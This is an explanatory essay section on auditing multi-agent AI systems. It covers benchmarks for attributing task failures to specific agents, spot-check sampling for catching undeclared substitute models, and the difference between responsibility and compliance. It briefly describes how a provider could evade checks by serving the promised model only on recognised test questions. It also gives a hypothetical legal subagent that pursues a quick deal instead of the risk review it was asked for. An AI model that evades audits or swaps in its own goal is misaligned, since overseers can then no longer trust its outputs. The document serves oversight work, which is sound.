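Even when a log names every agent, it is hard to find out whose mistake made the task fail. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected 184 logs of failed tasks from 127 teams of agents. Their dataset, Who&When, contains 126 logs of at most ten steps from automatically assembled teams and 58 logs of up to 130 steps from a human-designed team.

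Three experts marked the decisive error in each log, meaning the earliest mistake that, if corrected, would have made the task succeed. They judged this from the logs, without rerunning the tasks. The work took 84 hours in total, and they were unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of their answers.

The researchers then gave GPT-4o the same job. It identified the right agent 53.5 per cent of the time when given the whole log at once. It was best at finding the exact step when given the log one step at a time, but still found it only 14.2 per cent of the time.

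Newer methods trace how information passes between agents. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a team of agents had to count the films that appeared in two rankings. A web-browsing agent retrieved one ranking at step 12. An assistant overlooked a film in it at step 16, and the team answered five instead of six at step 19. The method links the three steps, checks what each agent had received and attributes the error to the assistant at step 16.

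Two other recent methods also follow these links. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, also look for loops in which agents repeat themselves without progress. Luo, Ling and Fang (2026), in *CoLFA*, use the hand-overs to decide which parts of the log a model should read in detail. The table gives results for all 184 logs:

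| Method | Model that read the log | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | None | 24% | 14% |
| Whole log at once | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 66% | 28% |
| Liao and colleagues | GPT-4o | 69% | 45% |
| Luo and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 70% | 46% |
| Deng and colleagues | GLM-5.2 | 72% | 53% |

The figures for random choice and Liao's method are averages of the published results for the two kinds of team, weighted by the number of logs. The comparison is rough because the methods used different models, and Luo's team also supplied the correct answer to each task. Still, Claude Sonnet 5.5 named the agent almost as well when it just read the whole log, so the new method helped mainly with finding the step.

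Scores fall sharply on long logs. Luo and colleagues found the exact step only 22 to 24 per cent of the time on 1,140 logs that averaged 156 steps.

Errors that researchers plant are much easier to find than natural ones. In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) found the exact step in 91 per cent of 6,257 failures with planted errors but in only 27 per cent of 218 natural failures. They trained their system separately on each dataset, so the smaller number of natural examples may explain part of the gap. But Deng's method, which needed no such training, also did much better on planted errors, finding the step 80 per cent of the time with GLM-5.2. Similarly, a laboratory whose fibre tests work well on clean raw cotton may do worse on a dyed shirt.

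For some failures, there may be no single right answer about which agent is to blame. If an orchestrator gives a vague instruction and a subagent misreads it, reasonable people can blame either. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) criticises benchmarks that assign blame with a single fixed label, and offers a benchmark that records several experts' views.

All these methods become less useful when the agents' names are missing from the log. In the keyed-tracing study, removing the names cut the share of correctly identified agents to 4 per cent at best, as expected, since the judge had to give names that the log no longer contained. Recovering the identities from the keyed signal raised the share to between 22 and 24 per cent.

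### How many spot checks are enough

A company that cannot check every subtask can check a random sample. Suppose that an undeclared agent did a share p of the subtasks, and that a test recognises such a case with probability s. One random check then finds a case with probability ps, so the chance that n checks find at least one is

1 − (1 − ps)ⁿ

If the undeclared agent did 10 per cent of the subtasks and the test is perfect, 22 checks give

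1 − 0.9²² ≈ 0.90

or a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one case. If the test catches only 70 per cent of cases, ps falls to 0.07 and the company needs 32 checks. Rarer substitution takes far more:

| Share done by an undeclared agent | Checks with a perfect test | Checks if the test catches 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 | 32 |
| 5% | 45 | 65 |
| 1% | 230 | 328 |

The formula assumes that the checks are independent, that the test never raises a false alarm, and that the number of subtasks is large. In a batch of only 100 subtasks, ten of them done by the undeclared agent, 20 perfect checks would be enough.

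Random selection does not make a test's mistakes independent. Suppose that there is a 70 per cent chance that the undeclared agent runs a model the test always recognises, and a 30 per cent chance that it runs a close relative the test never recognises. The test still catches 70 per cent of cases on average, but 32 checks now succeed with a probability of only

0.7 × (1 − 0.9³²) ≈ 0.68

No number of extra checks can raise this above 70 per cent. Using a different kind of test on some subtasks would help more.

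More checks also make a false alarm more likely. If a test wrongly flags 3 per cent of honest subtasks, 32 checks of an entirely honest team have a 62 per cent chance of producing at least one false alarm. The company should confirm a positive result before it accuses anyone, as with a positive cotton test.

The tests for model substitution don't fit this calculation directly, because they assess a batch of answers rather than a single subtask. In *API-TAIL*'s main test with short answers from a Qwen model, a batch of 200 contained about 20 substituted answers on average, yet the test detected the substitution only 33 per cent of the time. Checking 22 random answers with a method that made no errors would have detected it much more often. To check one subtask, a company would need evidence such as a keyed signal in a long enough passage or the outside provider's own records.

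The company should also wait until the agents have finished their subtasks before choosing which ones to check. A provider that can recognise a test question could use the promised model for the test and a cheaper one for everything else.

### The right agent can still do the wrong thing

Even if all the checks succeed and the company knows that its chosen legal subagent read every clause of a contract, the subagent may have looked for ways to close the deal quickly instead of looking for risks, as the company had asked. An undeclared agent, on the other hand, may have done exactly what the company wanted.

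Nian and colleagues therefore treat responsibility and compliance as separate questions in *Auditable Agents*. An auditor may be able to answer either one from a record without being able to answer the other. To check compliance, an auditor needs a rule and the facts it depends on. If a rule requires an agent to get approval before it emails customer data, and the log names the agent but leaves out approvals, the auditor cannot tell from the log whether the agent broke the rule.

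Some purposes are also hard to write as rules. An auditor can automatically check for a missing approval, but somebody has to read a contract review to judge whether it served the client. Similarly, knowing where cotton grew does not show how employers treated the people who picked it.
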